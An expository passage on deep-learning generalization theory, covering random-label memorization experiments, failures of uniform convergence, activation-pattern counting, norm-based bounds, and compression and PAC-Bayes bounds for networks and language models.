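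| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

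Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

One perfect fit to a random labeling is strong evidence that the small Inception network can fit many labelings. If it could fit only 5% of the labelings of these images, it would have had at most a 5% chance of fitting a random one. Specifying one labeling out of all possible ones takes 166,096 bits, and specifying one out of that 5% takes only about 4 fewer.

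Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any real-valued targets on any n distinct points in d dimensions. We choose a direction along which the points have different positions, and place one threshold before each point, no earlier than the previous point. Unit j outputs how far a point lies beyond threshold j, or 0 if the point lies before it. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second only the first two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one at a time. For positions 1, 2, 3, thresholds 0, 1, 2 and targets 1, 0, 1, the output weights are 1, −2 and 2. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this network needs 102,352 weights, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the table.

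Regularizers did not change the results much. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR10 labels. The networks still did well on true labels without any regularizers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary for good generalization nor enough to ensure it.

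Later work has looked for differences between networks that memorize and networks that learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the experiment and finds that the inner layers' weight matrices have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels still disagree substantially on new images. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) reports that quantum neural networks with few qubits and parameters can also fit random labels.

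As Zhao points out, bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, but this does not mean that deep networks cannot generalize.

### What a single bound has to cover

A bound computed from the architecture and n is the same for both Inception runs. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound has to be at least about 0.90. With true labels, the gap was only 14 points, but the bound is still at least about 0.90.

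This follows from the generality of the bound, which holds for every distribution, including those in which the labels are unrelated to the inputs. It also holds for every weight setting, including those no training run would reach, and for every training algorithm, including one that searches for the function whose training error is furthest from its true error.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why random labels undermine attempts to shrink the class to the functions that training actually finds. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the gap between training error and true error would be small for any labels. The true error has to be high on random labels, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

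Despite that argument, the functions that training finds may still form a small class for one particular distribution, such as photographs with correct labels.

### When uniform convergence itself fails

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where even this smallest possible class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

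The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a correct label y, which is 1 or −1, a few informative coordinates equal to 2yu, and D coordinates of Gaussian noise, each with variance 32/D. Here u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, n is the number of training examples, and D is much larger than n. Starting from zero weights, one step of gradient descent gives the informative coordinates the weights 2nu, and the noise coordinates the sum of yᵢzᵢ over the training examples, where zᵢ is the noise in example i.

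On a new input, the informative coordinates contribute 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about 32√(n/D). When D = 1,000n, this is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.

On a training example, the noise zᵢ also appears in the weights, so it contributes about 32y and the output is about 36y. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example while keeping the labels changes the noise's contribution to about −32y and the output to about −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

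The reversed sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction δ of samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every function in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, the original and the reversed sample are both outside the excluded set with probability at least 1/2. The bound must then hold for a classifier with true error almost 0 and error 1 on the reversed sample, so it must be almost 1, even though every function in the class has a tiny true error.

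Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a sample from the same distribution. The network got essentially all of these points wrong. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which hurt uniform convergence but barely affect the true error.

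The argument shows uniform convergence failing only in the harmless direction, since the classifier does worse on the reversed sample than on new data. It therefore does not apply to one-sided bounds, which only prevent the true error from being much larger than the training error. The swapping bound for networks with no training errors is one-sided, because it ignores functions that make mistakes on the sample. That bound is still vacuous in the linear example, because a linear classifier with more than n inputs can fit every labeling. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to truly one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques are two-sided in effect. They also do not rule out that uniform convergence works when training uses explicit regularization.

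*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that Nagarajan and Kolter's result is consistent with the fact that, in classification, a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. Learnability requires success on every distribution, while their result concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

### Counting only on the actual data

An error bound can use the typical number of labelings instead of the growth function, which helps if the data have low rank or if each unit takes only a few inputs.

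A 3-by-3 convolutional filter on a color image takes 27 numbers as input. It fits in 676 positions on a 28-by-28 image, so 50,000 images contain 33.8 million patches. The exact halfspace count gives one filter at most about 2⁵⁸³ activation patterns on all of these patches. A unit that takes all 2,352 numbers in an image as input has up to about 2^13,700 patterns on the 50,000 images, although it has far fewer points to label.

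These savings apply to a single unit and do not make the bound useful for a whole network. The small Inception network is convolutional, and Zhang and colleagues trained it to fit random labels on the actual CIFAR10 images. The number of labelings it can produce on those images is therefore close to the maximum, whatever method we use to count them.

Counting activation patterns on the actual data is more useful for training. Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, list the activation patterns of two successive hidden layers on the training data and turn training into a convex program. For a fixed width, the running time is polynomial in the number of examples and inputs. Solving the program finds the best weights for the training objective but gives no guarantee about new data.

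### Counting only the patterns that training reaches

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) fixed a network's weights and counted the regions of input space on which the activation pattern is constant, which is a different count from the growth function. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. But they proved that, under mild conditions on random weights, the average number within a cube is at most of order (number of units)^d for d-dimensional inputs, regardless of depth. Creating many more regions requires units that switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes very large or carefully coordinated weights.

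In networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the number of regions on a plane through the origin and two training images started near half the square of the number of units, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It changed little during training, and did not grow much even when the network had to memorize random data.

A class of functions can produce many labelings even if each function has few linear regions. A linear function has only one region, but halfspaces on d inputs shatter d + 1 points. The number of regions measures the complexity of one trained function, while the union bound depends on how many functions training could have produced.

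Liang and colleagues limited what training can produce by bounding the number of directions the hidden units settle into. The bound is 2P − 1, where P is the number of halfspace labelings of the training inputs. It does not depend on the network's width, but it is too large to give an error bound. For 100 points in the plane, the bound on directions is 19,803.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds how much activation patterns can change near a reference set of weights. If the data are separable with margin γ in a certain fixed feature space, the expected loss on new data is of order L⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithms, for networks with L layers. Some earlier bounds grew exponentially with L. The theorem also requires a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, which is about 10¹⁹ units per layer for L = 5 and γ = 0.1, ignoring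 constants and logarithms.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, use the number M of different activation patterns that a trained network has on its own training points. Their proof does not use a union bound, so M may depend on the trained weights. It uses *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much the predictions change when one training target changes. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expected gap is at most

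√(8RDσ²/n) + 2Dσ²/n,

where R is the expected training loss and D is the expected effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the fitted predictions respond to the data. M, together with a term for how much the network's gradient varies within each region, bounds the effective dimension up to a factor for the curvature of the training objective.

In one experiment, a network with 512 hidden units and 51,712 parameters learned from 2,048 points on a four-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions. Kharel and colleagues stress that M was far smaller than the number of parameters. Part of that gap is automatic, because M cannot exceed the number of points, which is about 25 times smaller than the number of parameters. A related experiment with 4,096 points is more informative, because a version of the effective dimension fell from 12.6 before training to 3.52 after it.

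Across six data sets, a score with the form of their bound was 1.6 to 2.9 times the observed gap. The score is not a guarantee, because it sets the noise factor to 1 and the experiment tests new inputs, while the theorem covers only new noise at the same inputs. The theorem also assumes that training ends at a well-behaved local minimum that responds smoothly to changes in the targets. In a small check of 24 such changes, 13 matched the predicted response, and 6 of those 13 were not at a local minimum.

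Another option is to change the training so that the network cannot memorize. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) studies self-adaptive training, a method that fails to fit random labels. On CIFAR10, the method's measured ability to fit random labels fell toward zero as the training set grew. An error bound requires this decrease, but the measurements do not prove a bound.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

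Bartlett's 1996 paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* showed that an error bound need not depend on the number of weights if the weights are small. The argument replaces the VC dimension with the *fat-shattering dimension* at a scale γ. A class shatters a set of points at scale γ if we can choose a threshold for each point so that, for every labeling, some function is at least γ above the threshold at points labeled 1 and at least γ below it at the others. The pseudodimension is defined the same way but without the required gap. Small weights cannot produce large gaps on many points, so the fat-shattering dimension can be finite when the VC dimension is infinite.

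Let f be the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every function is at most the fraction of training points that it labels wrongly or with an output smaller than γ in size, plus

√( (2/n)·( f·ln(50en/f)·log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

For f = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.75 at 10,000 points and 0.10 at a million. Bartlett bounds f for networks of sigmoid units in which each unit's absolute weights sum to at most A. The bound does not depend on the number of units, but it grows like A^(L(L+1)) for L layers, so with five layers, doubling A multiplies it by about a billion.

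Later researchers proved similar bounds for ReLU networks, using the sizes of the weight matrices and their distance from the random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter measured these quantities in networks with five layers of up to 1,024 units, trained on n MNIST examples with a weight update after each one. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further as the training set grew. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger. A bound based only on the number of parameters, however, falls like 1/√n.

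Weight size is also an unreliable guide to which model generalizes better. In linear models fitted exactly to MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. *When Quantum Meets AI* describes measures based on the score margin as among the strongest predictors of generalization, though predicting which of two networks generalizes better is easier than guaranteeing an error rate for either.

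### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound for a finite class gives every function the same share of the failure probability δ. We can instead choose a probability distribution P over the functions before seeing the data, called the *prior*, and give h the share δ·P(h). Hoeffding's inequality for each function, followed by the union bound, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

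true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound now differs for each function. If we can describe h in b bits, using a code fixed in advance, we can take P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ, so ln(1/P(h)) = b·ln 2. Compressing the trained network into fewer bits therefore tightens its bound.

This bound, unlike a count, can distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorized. Random CIFAR10 labels contain 166,096 bits of information, and almost no random labeling has a much shorter description, so any network that fits them all needs about that many bits. The margin is then √(ln 10/2) ≈ 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description, which would give a smaller margin.

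PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution Q over functions, such as a trained network with random noise added to its weights. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where the averages are over functions drawn from Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the prior. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that such bounds hold for all Q simultaneously, so we may choose Q after training.

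Suppose P adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the starting weights, and Q adds the same noise to the trained weights. The divergence is then (distance moved)²/(2s²). With a distance of 10, s = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the divergence is 5,000 and the margin is 0.22. More noise lowers the divergence but may raise the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the distance and found that it grew at least as fast as n^0.4, so for fixed s the margin falls no faster than n^(−0.1).

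PAC-Bayes also explains why a network can generalize without gradient descent. If we draw weights at random from P until the network fits the data, the resulting distribution is P restricted to the networks that fit. Its divergence from P is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a random network fits. Even if p is e^(−1,000), far too small for this to be a practical way to train, 50,000 examples give a margin of 0.10. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies such randomly drawn networks when they are deep, with continuous weights and noisy labels. It credits Buzaglo and colleagues with showing in 2024 that randomly drawn networks generalize when the labels have no noise and some network fits them all.

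Suppose a language model trains on 2 billion tokens (word fragments), treated as independent. The formula gives a margin of 0.26 for 100 million weights stored in 4 bits each, and 0.83 for a billion such weights. So a bound based on storage alone gets worse as the model grows, while real models usually get better.

*Requential Coding* (2026) has the strongest recent result on this problem. It compresses a model using training data that the model generates itself. For models of various sizes, each trained once on 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve with model size, as the true test loss does. Bounds from rounding the weights after training are competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data for their size. The previous best bounds for language models with a typical ratio of training data to model size came from rounding weights to 4 bits.

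Describing only part of a model makes the description shorter:

- **Updates.** *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes only the change that later training makes to an already trained model. If a change takes 1,000 numbers of 8 bits each, 100,000 examples give a margin of 0.17. The starting model must not have used those examples.
- **Prompts.** A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The margin is 0.11 with 10,000 examples and 0.76 with 200. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses priors that favor some prompts over others.
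- **Features.** *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) approximates a model by one that uses only P of m possible features. The logarithm of the number of choices is at most P·ln(em/P), the same closed form that bounds the binomial sum in the Sauer–Shelah lemma. For 100 of 16,384 features and 100,000 examples, the terms that depend on the sample size add up to 0.06 of the largest possible loss. The bound also includes the error of the approximation.

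Better inequalities also help. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), about models that grade other models' answers, uses a bound with a parameter that we can tune on the training data without adding a penalty to the bound. Earlier work on compressed language models had to fix that parameter in advance.

All these guarantees apply to the compressed or noisy model. If compression removes the irregularities that Nagarajan and Kolter describe, the guarantee may be good for the compressed model without explaining why the original network generalizes.

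### Where counting parameters still works

Parameter counting gives useful bounds when a network has far fewer parameters than examples. The network with 601 parameters needs about 500 examples per parameter for a guarantee of at most 10% error, if it makes no training errors.

Storing the weights in few bits lowers this requirement, because W weights of b bits each give a finite class with |H| at most 2^(bW), and the bound for finite classes then applies. The table shows the resulting margins for the 601 parameters at 95% confidence.

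| Bits per weight | Total bits | Margin, n = 10,000 | Margin, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38,464 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 19,232 | 0.82 | 0.082 |
| 8 | 4,808 | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 2,404 | 0.29 | 0.029 |

At a million points, the finite-class bound gives a smaller margin, even with 64-bit weights, than the 0.15 from the growth function and Massart's lemma. Its proof needs no second sample or random signs, so it avoids a factor of 2 in the margin. With 4-bit weights and no training errors, about 16,700 examples, or 28 per parameter, guarantee a true error of at most 10%. The possible weight values must be fixed before training, and the training error must be measured on the rounded network.

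Sparse networks also have shorter descriptions. Describing a network with s nonzero weights out of W takes log₂C(W,s) bits for their positions and b bits for each of their values. If 100,000 of a million 4-bit weights are nonzero, that is about 869,000 bits instead of 4 million. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* cites evidence that removing 80–90% of a network's weights often leaves its test error unchanged.

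Counting also suits proofs that a network is too small for a task, because such a proof must rule out every setting of the weights, including those that training never finds. The proof for dense networks combines a counting bound with compression. Any densely connected ReLU network of fixed depth with bounded weights is close to a network of bounded size, however wide the original is, so extra width cannot get around the VC bound.
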